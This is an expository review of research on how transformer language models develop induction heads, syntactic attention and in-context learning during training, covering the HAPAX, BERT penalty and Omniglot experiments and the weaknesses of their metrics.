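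However, withholding the answer introduces a bias in the other direction. In a few-shot prompt, each answer follows the same separator, such as a colon. HAPAX trains a model to predict that whatever followed a token before will not follow it again, so the model should tend to avoid answers already given. This lowers accuracy if the right answer is among them and raises it if the researchers have withheld that answer. The effect can be large. When labeling texts as positive or negative, the HAPAX model with 2.8 billion parameters was right 28.8 percent of the time with standard prompts, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing, and 86.7 percent of the time with the answer withheld. In the second case, all five examples carried the label that was wrong for the test text, so avoiding that label was nearly enough to answer correctly. Part of HAPAX's lead in the second evaluation therefore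 probably comes from elimination rather than greater skill at the tasks.

The most trustworthy comparison comes from tasks in which answers rarely repeat, because the two evaluations then agree. HAPAX did better on these tasks, forming plurals correctly 76.6 percent of the time against 63.9 percent for the vanilla model, and past tenses 78.2 percent of the time against 55.3 percent. It also translated better, although both models did so poorly. Both models did better on most tasks with five examples than with one, so they were learning from the prompt and not just recalling facts.

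The larger models gave a similar result. HAPAX averaged 25.2 percent against 23.0 with standard prompts, and 30.3 against 18.4 with the answer withheld.

Thresholded-HAPAX, which suppressed copying more thoroughly, did worse. It averaged 10.9 percent with standard prompts and 12.8 percent with the answer withheld, below the vanilla model in both cases. The losses were uneven. Accuracy on plurals fell to 23.4 percent, while naming capitals stayed about level with the vanilla model (29.1 against 29.6 percent) and translation improved to 7.9 percent. Abstractive learning may need some copying, and the basic version may have left just enough, but in that case thresholding should have harmed all three tasks. Şahin and colleagues point out that the similarity threshold removes many related words of the same language but few pairs of words from different languages, which fits the uneven results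 better. They did not run a random-masking control at the 52.5 percent rate, so abstractive learning may still depend on some copying.

FV heads also formed in the HAPAX model, and ablating them reduced abstractive accuracy more than ablating the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores did. *Concept heads*, which copy whole words or their meanings rather than single tokens, formed too, with scores similar to those in the vanilla model.

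### A metric that mostly measures copying

These results seem to conflict with earlier evidence that in-context learning arrives together with induction heads. Much of that evidence uses the *token-loss difference*, the comparison of late and early tokens that Olsson and colleagues introduced:

$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

$L_{50}$ and $L_{500}$ are the average losses on the 50th and 500th tokens, so a positive value counts as good use of context.

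Token-loss difference is a flawed measure of in-context learning because later tokens are also easier to copy. The further a token is into a text, the more pairs have come before it, and the more likely it is to complete a pair that has already appeared. A model that learns to copy therefore improves more on the 500th token than on the 50th, even if it has learned nothing else about using context. In two additional training runs, the vanilla model's token-loss difference rose to 0.45 at step 1,600 and then settled at about 0.42, while the HAPAX model's stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative. By this metric alone, the HAPAX model would seem to have lost its in-context learning, but it could still form plurals and name capitals from examples.

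Şahin and colleagues then recomputed the metric using only texts in which neither token could be copied. The abrupt rise disappeared, and both models improved gradually, with no statistically significant difference between them. Kapl and colleagues found the same division when they ablated heads in three fully trained models built in different ways. Few-shot accuracy fell more when they removed FV heads, and the token-loss difference fell more when they removed induction heads. The metric does measure a real use of context, but mainly copying.

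This affects how to interpret an influential experiment by Olsson and colleagues that changed the architecture so that a single layer could perform induction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites it as causal evidence that ablating a finished model cannot provide. One-layer models acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and in deeper models the transition came earlier. But because Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference, the result shows that making induction easier makes copying emerge earlier, and provides little evidence about abstractive tasks.

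The same problem affects a newer study that appears to contradict HAPAX. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) estimated which training samples contributed most to induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. The most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code. Removing them from a stretch of training delayed the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form earlier. Doing the same with random samples had almost no effect. In-context learning rose and fell with the induction heads, which the researchers present as direct causal evidence of a link. However, they measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token minus the average loss on the first 50, which is essentially the same metric with the sign reversed. They didn't test whether the models could do abstractive tasks, so their findings about induction heads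 and copying can be correct without conflicting with HAPAX.

### Where the remaining prefix matching comes from

HAPAX reduced prefix matching without eliminating it, although the loss did not reward repeating an exact pair. Şahin and colleagues suspected that previous-token heads were the cause. These heads are useful for more than copying, such as piecing together words split into several tokens. Once they exist, a later head may match prefixes simply because the information it needs is available.

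To test this, the researchers took the vanilla model at step 5,000, when layer 4 had a strong previous-token head but no strong prefix-matching head had formed in layer 4 or earlier. They ran this model on random repeated sequences, recorded the output of layer 4, and inserted it at the same point in the model's untrained initial version. The later layers therefore had random weights but received information about previous tokens. The highest prefix-matching score among their heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

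The three heads with the highest scores after the insertion were also among the vanilla model's top five at the end of training. Two of the top three heads in the finished HAPAX model also scored higher after the insertion. The two models started from the same random weights, so some heads seem to have had a slight tendency toward prefix matching from the beginning, and previous-token information brought out that tendency.

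This helps explain which heads ended up matching prefixes, but not how strongly they did so. One HAPAX head exceeded 80 percent, far above a score of 0.122, so most of its strength must have come from training.

### What remains of the prerequisite claim

HAPAX counts heavily against the strong version of the claim, which is that a model must abruptly form many induction heads before it can learn abstractive tasks. If that were true, suppressing induction heads from the start should have made abstractive learning late, weak or absent. Instead, abstractive learning was as good as in the vanilla model on the tasks that allow a fair comparison, and accuracy with the answer withheld began to rise at about the same time in both models. By contrast, suppressing syntactic attention in BERT throughout training did lasting damage to its grammatical abilities.

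The fact that finished models use induction heads does not support the strong claim either. Crosbie and Shutova (2025), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated a small share of these heads in two large models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Accuracy at recognizing abstract patterns fell by up to about 32 percent, to nearly chance level. This shows that the finished models rely on induction heads, but it doesn't show that they needed them in order to learn.

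The November 2025 version of the HAPAX paper concluded that inductive copying is not essential for learning abstractive tasks, while the revised version says only that the developmental link between the two is weaker than previously thought. The revised claim is easier to defend because the HAPAX model kept one strong prefix-matching head and about a third of the vanilla model's copying accuracy, which may have been enough to support abstractive learning. In the small transformers that Singh and colleagues studied, one active head in the second layer was enough to learn the task.

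The previous-token heads also remained, so HAPAX does not test whether the first half of the induction circuit is a prerequisite. Ablating the top two previous-token heads reduced the vanilla model's accuracy to nearly zero. The same kind of ablation affected the HAPAX model less, and Thresholded-HAPAX less still, which suggests that training without copying distributes the computation over more components. No one has trained a model of this size without previous-token heads and then looked for FV heads.

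The main comparison also uses only one random seed. Şahin and colleagues retrained both models with two other seeds, on different hardware and with a different number format. The vanilla models had 8 and 9 heads above the 80 percent mark, compared with 1 and 2 for HAPAX. In both pairs, the two models' accuracy with the answer withheld stayed below 3 percent until step 3,000 and then rose together. These runs support the overall pattern, but the detailed task results come from a single pair at each model size.

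Induction heads might speed up abstractive learning even if they are not necessary for it. The similar timing in the HAPAX and vanilla models is evidence against a large speed-up, but the comparison is confounded. Because the HAPAX loss averages over only 68.3 percent of the positions, each remaining token carries about 1.46 times its usual weight. The HAPAX model therefore trained more heavily on tokens that it could not copy, which could have hidden a delay caused by the missing induction heads.

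Other groups have varied the training signal for induction without repeating the HAPAX test. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, gave induction-related tokens zero, one, two or four times their normal weight in the loss of a 3-million-parameter model. Zero weight almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, while the higher weights made them form sooner and become stronger. This shows that researchers can control when the circuit forms, but Wang and Murfet did not measure any abstractive ability that might depend on it.

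Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to encourage induction instead. They mixed short random sequences, each followed by an exact copy, into the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and used fewer of these sequences as training went on. Few-shot accuracy did not improve consistently, and at 1 billion parameters the model trained only on natural text did best on a set of simple function tasks. These results don't support the idea that more practice at copying improves few-shot learning. But the study is a weak test of whether such practice speeds up learning, because the researchers examined only the final checkpoints and the artificial sequences replaced some natural text. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text also had stronger induction heads, so at that size the intervention did not produce the early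 structure whose benefits it was meant to test.

Models can also do well with fewer induction heads if they have another way to copy. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added an output component that predicts the next token by pointing to an earlier position in the text. Their models relied on fewer induction heads, yet reached the final loss of ordinary models 1.25 to 2 times faster at 1.7 billion parameters. They also more accurately predicted the tokens they did not copy. Because these models were better at copying than ordinary ones, the results don't show whether copying is a prerequisite, but they do suggest that a model can get the benefits of copying without a full set of induction heads.

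## Suppressing syntactic attention with a penalty

Researchers can also penalize an attention pattern directly, whereas HAPAX changes which tokens count toward the loss. Chen and colleagues did this for syntactic attention in BERT in 2023, in the first detailed experiment of this kind on a language model. In separate runs, they suppressed this early structure throughout training, promoted it, and suppressed it for periods of different lengths. This let them test whether later abilities depend on the structure and whether it hinders other learning.

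### Heads that link related words

BERT is a *masked* language model. During training it reads a text with 15 percent of the tokens hidden and predicts them from the words on both sides. In "The bird builds ugly nests", grammar links "ugly" to "nests", the noun it describes, and "nests" to "builds", the verb whose object it is. In this analysis, every word except the main one depends on exactly one other word, its *parent*. As BERT trains, some attention heads specialize in one type of link. One head may attend between adjectives and their nouns, another between verbs and their objects. Chen and colleagues call this *syntactic attention structure* (SAS).

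They measure it with the *unlabeled attachment score* (UAS), which is the share of words whose parent the attention heads pick out correctly. Each head $h$ guesses the parent of word $x_i$ by taking the word with the strongest attention to or from it:

$$\hat p_h(x_i) = \arg\max_{x_j} \max\left(\alpha^h_{ij}, \alpha^h_{ji}\right)$$

Here $\alpha^h_{ij}$ is the attention from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $h$. UAS measures how often the most accurate head for each type of link is right, using 1,000 annotated documents from the *Wall Street Journal*. A high UAS means that some heads attend to the right words, but not that the rest of the network uses this information.

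### The penalty and its sign

To control SAS, Chen and colleagues add a term to the loss:

$$L(x) = L_{MLM}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

$$\gamma(x_i,x_j) = \max_h \alpha^h_{ij} + \max_h \alpha^h_{ji}$$

$L_{MLM}$ is the ordinary loss on the hidden tokens, and $D(x_i)$ is the set of words whose parent is $x_i$. For each linked pair, $\gamma$ uses the largest attention weight in each direction, over all heads in all layers, so the penalty still applies if the pattern moves to another head. An automatic parser supplies the links in the training text.

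If the coefficient $\lambda$ is positive, attention between related words raises the loss, so training suppresses SAS; a negative $\lambda$ has the opposite effect. For suppression, the researchers used $\lambda = 0.001$. Even with this small coefficient, the penalty can be a substantial part of the total loss, because it sums over every linked pair in a sequence of 512 tokens. As the formula is written, 400 pairs at the maximum value of 2 would add 0.8 to a prediction loss of about 2.

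### First the attention pattern, then the grammar

Chen and colleagues test grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. Only one sentence in each pair is acceptable. For example, "These patients do respect themselves" is paired with "These patients do respect himself". The model is correct if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence, so guessing would score 0.50.

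In ordinary training, with three random seeds, the loss drops steeply over a stretch of 20,000 to 30,000 steps. UAS shoots up at the start of this drop and then levels off. The loss keeps falling, and BLiMP accuracy begins its own sharp rise soon afterward. The researchers call the two turning points the *structure onset* and the *capabilities onset*. They place each at the step $t$ where the curve $f$ bends upward most sharply, that is, where

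$$[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t-\Delta)]$$

is largest for a fixed interval $\Delta$. The jumps remain when they replace both accuracy scores with continuous measures, so they do not come from counting answers as simply right or wrong. Five public BERT runs with saved checkpoints are compatible with this account, but the checkpoints are too far apart to confirm which rise comes first.

### Four ways of training BERT

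To test whether BERT needs SAS to learn grammar, Chen and colleagues trained it under four conditions, again with three seeds each. The table gives the loss and the average scores on BLiMP and GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. They fine-tuned the model on each GLUE task before testing it. By step 100,000, each model had processed about 13 billion tokens; the paper's figure of 13 million seems to be a mistake.

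| Training condition | Loss, 100,000 steps | GLUE | BLiMP | Loss, 300,000 steps | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| SAS promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| SAS suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| SAS suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

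Suppressing SAS throughout training lowered the BLiMP score at step 100,000 from 0.74 to 0.67, and these models showed no clear onset of either SAS or grammar. By step 300,000 they had almost caught up with the ordinary models on GLUE but not on BLiMP. The lasting harm was greater on BLiMP, as one would expect if grammar depended on SAS. Their BLiMP score also fell further, from 0.67 to 0.62, but this may be noise because the later figure has a standard error of 0.05.

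Promoting syntactic attention raised the loss and lowered GLUE scores far more than suppressing it did, yet it left BLiMP scores intact. A model can evidently become much worse in general without losing its grammar, so general damage is not a good explanation for suppression's effect on BLiMP.

Chen and colleagues also report that the capabilities onset always came after the structure onset, even when they moved the structure onset to other points in training. This is better evidence of dependence than the order in a single ordinary run. The evidence would be stronger if they had also reported the size of the gap, because a capabilities onset that closely follows the structure onset each time it is moved is harder to explain by chance than one that just comes later.

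The same experiments also show signs of competition between SAS and another strategy. Promoting SAS improved the loss early in training but worsened it later. When SAS was suppressed, the loss dropped sharply at about step 6,000, sooner than in ordinary training, and these models briefly did better than both the ordinary models and those with SAS promoted. Chen and colleagues conclude that the suppressed models were learning an alternative strategy that SAS normally holds back.

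With this strategy, the model seems to use distant words more and nearby grammar less. The researchers hid one word in short passages of different lengths and tracked how well the model could recover it. With SAS suppressed, recovery improved first for the longest passages and then for shorter ones. The model also attended less to the words closest to the hidden one and focused on a few words that could be anywhere in the text. This evidence is suggestive, but attention weights are an uncertain guide to which words affect a prediction.

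### Ending the penalty at different times

If SAS competes with something useful, suppressing it for a while and then letting it form might help. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a series of models with $\lambda = 0.001$ at first and $\lambda = 0$ from a chosen step onward. Ranadive and colleagues had done much the same with class selectivity in image networks, mostly varying when the penalty began.

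The outcome depended on the timing:

- After a brief suppression, SAS appeared sooner than in ordinary training and its rise was larger. The best model by loss at step 100,000 was the one released at step 3,000.
- As the suppression grew longer, the rise came later and became smaller, until there was no clear rise at all.
- Models released at about step 6,000, while the alternative strategy was taking hold, were the worst on every overall measure. They were worse than models released later, which never had the rise in SAS.

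A model released later has less time to train without the penalty before step 100,000. To check whether this caused the pattern, the researchers also compared all the models 50,000 steps after release. The pattern was the same.

Chen and colleagues interpret the second result to mean that the network settles on one strategy or the other. Once the alternative strategy is established, SAS no longer rises suddenly. This is expected if the strategies compete, since whichever forms first removes most of the reward for learning the other. Neither dependence nor competition predicts the dip at step 6,000, where releasing the model from the penalty during the transition is worse than releasing it afterward. The researchers suggest that a network is fragile during any abrupt transition, and that changing the training objective then can do lasting harm. They did not test this by changing something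 unrelated to syntax at the same step. The learning rate also complicates the comparison because it rises steadily for the first 10,000 steps, so models released at steps 3,000 and 6,000 start learning without the penalty at different rates as well as in different states.

Brief suppression sped up learning for a time, but there is no good evidence that it led to a better model. At step 100,000, the loss was 1.75 with brief suppression and 1.77 without it, a significant difference by the researchers' test. But they had chosen to lift the penalty at step 3,000 because that setting gave the lowest loss at step 100,000, and picking the best of several settings exaggerates its advantage. By step 300,000, both losses were 1.55, and the differences in quality were no longer significant.

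It is also not obvious what the brief suppression removed. In ordinary training SAS rises well after step 10,000, so a penalty that ends at step 3,000 can only have discouraged the first weak tendency to attend to related words. Chen and colleagues think that the network learned associations between words during this time, which later helped it build SAS. If so, those associations would be a candidate scaffold for SAS, but nobody has tested this by suppressing them.

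### Is there a critical period?

The timed-release design comes from research on critical periods, which began with studies of animals. A kitten deprived of sight in one eye during its first weeks may never see well with that eye. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for the same effect in image classifiers. They trained on blurred images for a number of epochs, then on sharp images for another 160. If the blur lasted longer than the first 40 to 60 epochs, the damage was permanent, and the error was up to three times as high as usual. When they varied the start of a 40-epoch period of blur, it did the most harm if it began around epoch 30 and little or none if it began late.

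The networks did recover from two other early disturbances, upside-down images and scrambled labels. Replacing the images with pure noise did less damage than blurring them. According to Achille and colleagues, a network learns nothing about images from noise but learns from blur that images have no fine detail. The harm therefore comes less from the missing experience than from what the network learns instead, which resembles how the alternative strategy blocks SAS in BERT.

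Achille and colleagues also used Fisher information to measure how strongly a network's output depends on its weights. Fisher information rose quickly early in training and then fell, and the networks were most sensitive to blur while it was high. They interpret the fall as the network losing its ability to reorganize. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds critical periods even in networks simple enough to analyze mathematically. In those networks, these periods depend mainly on the number of layers and the structure of the data.

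Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about whether BERT has a critical period for SAS. In the main text they suggest that the start of the alternative strategy ends such a period, which fits the results for models released late. In one appendix they say that the term doesn't apply, because the network learns the suppressed behavior as soon as the penalty allows it. This fits the models released early. In another appendix they write that the critical period "does not continue to hold at scale". They base this on the runs of 300,000 steps, but the only timed-release model in that comparison was released at step 3,000, before the supposed period had ended. It is still unknown whether a model released late would eventually develop SAS.

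Research on language learning shows that a late start in a language is not always a handicap for a neural network. People usually find a second language harder to learn after early childhood. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) found this effect in language models only when a term added to the loss partway through training made the weights harder to change. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (Koga, Kando and Miyao, 2025) tested how well speech models distinguish the sounds of a language, and found that models tended to do better in their second language when it was introduced later. Both studies delayed the data rather than penalizing an internal structure, so they do not directly contradict the BERT result.

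### What else the penalty might damage

The main objection to the dependence claim is that the penalty may directly harm the model's grammatical ability. To choose between "themselves" and "himself", a model needs information about "patients". While active, the penalty discourages every head from attending along the links that connect these words, so the model may fail because it cannot collect this information when it answers. SAS would then be a working part of the later ability, like the previous-token head in the induction circuit, and suppressing it would not show whether it also helped that ability to form.

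The models whose penalty was lifted late help to separate these possibilities, because they could then attend to related words for tens of thousands of steps. They did not develop the sharp rise in SAS, and their loss was significantly worse than the ordinary models' loss. Yet Chen and colleagues describe the overall damage to quality, including BLiMP, as limited, and they accept that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what SAS normally supports. A sudden rise in SAS is therefore unlikely to be strictly necessary for grammar, and the most harm seems to come from never lifting the penalty.

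Syntactically related words often stand next to each other, so the penalty also discourages attention to neighbors, and the suppressed models did attend less to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues reply that their penalty is as targeted as they could make it, and that the real cause must at least be closely associated with SAS. They report no control that applies an equally strong penalty to pairs of unrelated words at the same distances. If BLiMP stayed at 0.74 under that penalty, the case for syntax would be much stronger. Promotion rules out general damage as the explanation, but it also encourages attention to nearby words, so it can't rule out a shortage of that attention.

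Comparing finished models raises a different doubt. Chen and colleagues scored 25 public BERT models that differ only in their random seed and found no significant relation between syntactic attention (UAS) and grammatical ability (BLiMP). Taken at face value, this means that models with more syntactic attention are not better at grammar. However, they report an $R^2$ of −317, which is hard to interpret because an ordinary regression line cannot produce that value on the data used to fit it.

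This is compatible with grammar depending on SAS. All 25 models had presumably acquired the structure, and a certain amount of it may be enough. The runs with SAS promoted support such a threshold, because their grammar began improving rapidly while UAS was still rising. The comparison between finished models counts against a simple "more is better" relation, as does the BLiMP score of only 0.74 when SAS was promoted throughout training.

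### A pattern that stays

SAS doesn't fade in BERT. UAS rises sharply and then stays roughly level, though it is less stable in some runs than in others. The case is therefore evidence about whether a later ability needs an early structure, but not about why such structures fade. To count as a scaffold, SAS would also have to lose its original role.

It might lose that role while the attention pattern remains. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, studied four heads in GPT-2 that attend from verbs to their subjects. In "The flower by the bed is", they forced all four heads to attend from "is" only to "bed". If the model relied on these heads to identify the subject, it should now prefer "made" to "blooming" as the next word. On a scale from 0 (the model behaves as if "bed" were the subject) to 1 (as if "flower" were), the average over 46 such sentences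 fell only from 0.94 to 0.72.

They then did the same to random sets of four other heads. On this measure, the random heads had the larger effect in 12.3 percent of resampled comparisons, too often to conclude that the syntactic heads matter more. On a second measure, which covers all possible next words, the random heads had the larger effect in 3.5 percent of comparisons, just below their 5 percent threshold.

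Timkey and Linzen offer two explanations. Information about the subject may also reach the verb by other routes, or the heads may be remnants of a structure that mattered more earlier in training. They could not test the second idea because GPT-2 has no public training checkpoints. The experiment used GPT-2 rather than BERT and covered only one sentence pattern, but it shows why a steady UAS is weak evidence that the heads remain equally important. Repeating it on a series of BERT checkpoints would show whether BERT's syntactic heads also become less important while still attending to the same words.

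### Syntactic attention and human reading

The effect of suppression also depends on what one wants the model to do. People slow down at words that are hard to predict, so researchers use language models to predict reading times. They first predict the times from simple features such as word length and frequency, then add the model's *surprisal* for each word, $-\log P(w_i \mid w_{<i})$, and measure how much the prediction improves:

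$$\Delta LL = LL_{base+surp} - LL_{base}$$

$LL$ is the log-likelihood of the observed reading times, so a higher $\Delta LL$ means a better fit to human readers. During training, this fit improves up to a point and then usually levels off or declines, even though the model keeps getting better at predicting text.

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, found that the turning point comes at about the time syntactic and induction heads appear. They compared small GPT-2 models they had trained with three Pythia models. These models' turning points span three orders of magnitude in training tokens, and the timing matched in three of the four collections of reading times. The exception was MECO, an eye-tracking collection with known errors.

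They first looked for the cause by ablating one head at a time at five checkpoints of each of five models. They checked whether the fit to reading times improved more when the ablated head had a stronger syntactic or induction pattern. This gave 200 correlations across the four collections. More than half were not significant, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The direction of the effect also differed between model families, as ablating heads with a stronger syntactic pattern tended to improve the fit in the GPT-2 models and worsen it in the Pythia models.

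They then suppressed SAS by training two-layer GPT-2 models on 10 billion tokens with the penalty of Chen and colleagues, at $\lambda = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.01$. The penalty reduced SAS, and BLiMP scores fell further under the stronger setting, so the link between SAS and grammar also appears in a model that reads only from left to right. At the end of training, the suppressed models generally fitted human reading times better than the ordinary model did. On Natural Stories, a collection of self-paced reading times, the ordinary model's fit declined, while the fit leveled off under the weaker penalty and kept improving under the stronger one. On the Dundee eye-tracking collection, the suppressed models fitted worse than the ordinary model around the turning point, but their fit declined less afterward and was better by the end. Many of the suppressed runs still showed some decline.

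A similar penalty on induction heads gave less consistent results. It worsened the fit on MECO at both penalty strengths and on Natural Stories at the weaker one. Aoyama and Wilcox applied this penalty to artificial repeated sequences. When the HAPAX researchers tried that method, it left copying in natural text largely intact. The usual loss-based measure of in-context learning fell in the two-layer models, so the penalty had some effect on natural text, but the near-zero induction scores on random tokens probably overstate that effect.

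Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that the decline comes from how the network learns after these heads appear, not from the heads themselves. The contrast between their two experiments fits this view, but a difference in method could also explain it. They ablated heads one at a time, which can hide the effect of redundant heads, while suppression acts on all of them at once. Ablating whole groups of heads would be a fairer comparison.

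The suppression result is also confounded. Past the turning point, weaker language models tend to fit human reading times better than stronger ones, and the penalized models were weaker in at least some respects. Part of their better fit may therefore come from worse prediction in general. Ruling this out would require models that are equally weak for a reason unrelated to syntax. Even so, the penalty damaged the models' grammar but made them more like human readers, so whether SAS helps or hinders depends on the outcome measured.

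### How much data syntactic attention needs

In an ordinary training run, the number of steps and the amount of text increase together. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) separated the two by training a small BERT, with four layers of eight heads, on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences. Each sequence had 128 tokens, and the masked positions stayed the same throughout training. For each set and each of five seeds, they measured UAS at the checkpoint with the lowest loss on unseen text.

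Syntactic attention structure (SAS) appeared sharply once the training set was large enough. Models with too little data soon began to memorize it and never showed the sudden drop in loss that accompanies SAS. More passes over a small set did not make up for the lack of data. With larger sets, SAS rose abruptly and then stayed until the end of training, as in the experiments of Chen and colleagues. The four most common types of grammatical link emerged at about the same data size. The exact threshold depends on the learning rate, because the researchers chose each checkpoint by its loss and did not train every model to convergence.

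Catteau and colleagues did not penalize SAS or test grammatical ability, so their BERT experiments cannot show what depends on SAS. Their overall UAS is also not comparable with the earlier figures, because it uses the single best head for all types of link, while Chen and colleagues choose a separate head for each type.

They also analyze a much simpler attention model, which has to find the one informative token in a sequence of noise. Whether its heads specialize depends on the ratio of the number of training sequences to the number of dimensions of each token. Below a critical ratio, the heads do not specialize. They may still differ, but only because they fit accidents of the training data, so different attention patterns are not by themselves a sign of useful specialization. When the informative tokens contain several features of unequal strength, the heads learn the strongest feature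 first and need more data for each weaker one.

This order holds for the best solution at each data size, regardless of how training reaches it. In a limiting case, the researchers show that the amount of data needed for the first specialization and the training time it takes both depend on the curvature of the loss at the starting point. Structures can therefore appear one after another during training because the later ones need more data, even if the earlier ones didn't help them form. This might partly explain why grammatical ability follows SAS in BERT.

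## Restricting data and transplanting weights in small models

In-context learning (ICL) in small transformers can fade, unlike syntactic attention in BERT. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks for much longer than earlier experiments had and found that ICL appeared, peaked and then vanished while the training loss kept falling. These networks learn from artificial data, so researchers can choose data on which only one strategy works. Researchers can also move a layer from one network into another and see what the rest of the second network learns.

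### In-context learning that disappears

The 2023 networks had 12 layers and learned to label handwritten characters from Omniglot, a collection with 20 drawings of each of 1,623 characters. Each input consisted of eight labeled drawings followed by an unlabeled one, the query. Three of the eight drawings showed the same character as the query, and three showed one other character, so that the network could not just choose the most frequent label. The network could find a matching drawing in the input and copy its label (ICL). Because each character kept its label throughout training, the network could instead recall the label from its weights (in-weights learning, IWL).

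Singh and colleagues measured each strategy with inputs on which only that strategy works. For ICL, they used drawings of two characters and gave them the labels 0 and 1 at random, so recalled labels were useless and guessing would score 50 percent. For IWL, they left the query's character out of the eight labeled drawings.

Stephanie Chan and colleagues had used the same settings in 2022 but stopped after 500,000 steps, before ICL reached its peak. Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps. Accuracy on the ICL test rose and then fell, while accuracy on the IWL test slowly increased. The networks saw the same drawings and labels repeatedly, so they had many chances to learn which label belongs to which character. They were not memorizing whole sequences, because they saw at most 1.6 billion of more than 10²⁷ possible ones.

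ICL's fading is surprising because ICL is enough to solve the training task. It also faded when the researchers changed the network's depth, changed the number of characters, or replaced the drawings with word vectors from the LLaMA language models. Penalizing large weights could keep it from fading.

The researchers suspected that the two strategies compete for space in the residual stream. In networks with a wider residual stream, ICL peaked higher and faded more slowly. Width might simply make ICL easier, so the researchers also trained networks on data that allowed only one strategy. Extra width consistently helped IWL but not ICL, which supports the idea of competition. However, this evidence is indirect, and it doesn't explain why ICL appears at all if the network ends up using a different strategy.

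### One sequence, four tests

In 2025, Singh and colleagues reproduced the effect in a network small enough to analyze in detail, with two attention layers of eight heads each and no feed-forward layers. Each input contains only two labeled drawings and a query. The researchers flipped and rotated the Omniglot drawings to produce 12,800 characters for training, each with 20 drawings and its own label.

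Suppose that in training, character X always has the label 24 and character Y always has the label 25. Two other characters, A and B, have the labels 6 and 7. In each row of the table, the query is a new drawing of X.

| Input | Labeled drawings before the query | Answer | Strategy that gives this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | X 24, Y 25 | 24 | Any of them |
| ICL test | X 0, Y 1 | 0 | Copying the label of the matching drawing |
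| IWL test | A 6, B 7 | 24 | Recalling the label without help from the input |
| CIWL test | A 24, B 7 | 24 | Recalling which of the labels present belongs to X |
| Flip test | X 25, Y 24 | 25 or 24 | ICL gives 25, CIWL gives 24 |

CIWL, or context-constrained in-weights learning, is the hybrid strategy. The researchers compare only the network's scores for the two labels present, except on the IWL test, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. The Flip test counts the ICL answer as correct and shows which strategy dominates when the network is capable of both.

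ICL and CIWL were both present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. Accuracy on the Flip test first rose above 50 percent, showing that ICL dominated, then fell to zero as CIWL took over. By the end, the network scored 98.7 percent on the CIWL test but had learned almost no pure IWL. Even in a run 16 times as long, it chose the right label out of all 12,800 only 0.08 percent of the time, compared with 0.008 percent by chance.

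The mechanism that replaces ICL in this network is therefore not plain recall. Singh and colleagues had already found a sign of this in an appendix to the 2023 work. When they added the correct label to the IWL test, beside the wrong drawing, accuracy began to rise sooner than on the ordinary test.

### The switch in Layer 1

At the end of training, the heads in Layer 2 attend from the query to its correct label, regardless of which drawing is next to that label, and copy the label to the output. Singh and colleagues confirmed the copying by manually setting the attention of individual heads. The more a head attended to a label, the more strongly the network predicted that label. Cutting the direct connection from Layer 1 to the output lowered accuracy on the CIWL test only from 98.7 to 98.5 percent, so Layer 1 contributes almost nothing to the output directly.

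Yet Layer 2 relies heavily on Layer 1's output. Accuracy fell to 57.5 percent when the researchers removed Layer 1's contribution to the keys in Layer 2, and to 59.3 percent when they removed its contribution to the values. This is puzzling, because a single-layer network can learn CIWL just as well.

This happens because CIWL uses the same Layer 2 as the induction circuit. In the training input X 24, Y 25, X, under ICL, a Layer 1 head at 24 attends to the preceding token and records X at 24's position. Layer 2 then matches the final X to that position and copies the label 24.

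Under CIWL, the Layer 1 head at 24 attends to 24 itself. Singh and colleagues believe it then converts the label into a typical drawing of X, which the network has learned from many examples. Layer 2 makes the same comparison as before and copies 24. The strategies differ only in whether the record of X comes from the input or from the weights. This explains the Flip test results. The drawing of X is next to 25 in that test, so ICL puts the record of X at 25, while CIWL puts it at 24. The researchers could not verify directly that Layer 1 produces a typical drawing, but the attention patterns and the following experiment are consistent with this explanation.

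The researchers combined weights from different checkpoints of the same run, without further training. First they put the Layer 2 and output weights from the end of training into every earlier checkpoint. For checkpoints after the initial plateau, the combined networks behaved almost exactly like the originals. They performed ICL at the checkpoints where the original did, even though their Layer 2 came from a network that had switched to CIWL.

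Then they did the reverse, keeping the input embeddings and Layer 1 from one checkpoint and taking everything else from later ones. The network still behaved as it had at the earlier checkpoint, so the change from ICL to CIWL must lie in the first half of the network. The attention patterns narrow it down to the Layer 1 heads, where attention from a label gradually shifts from the previous token to the label itself.

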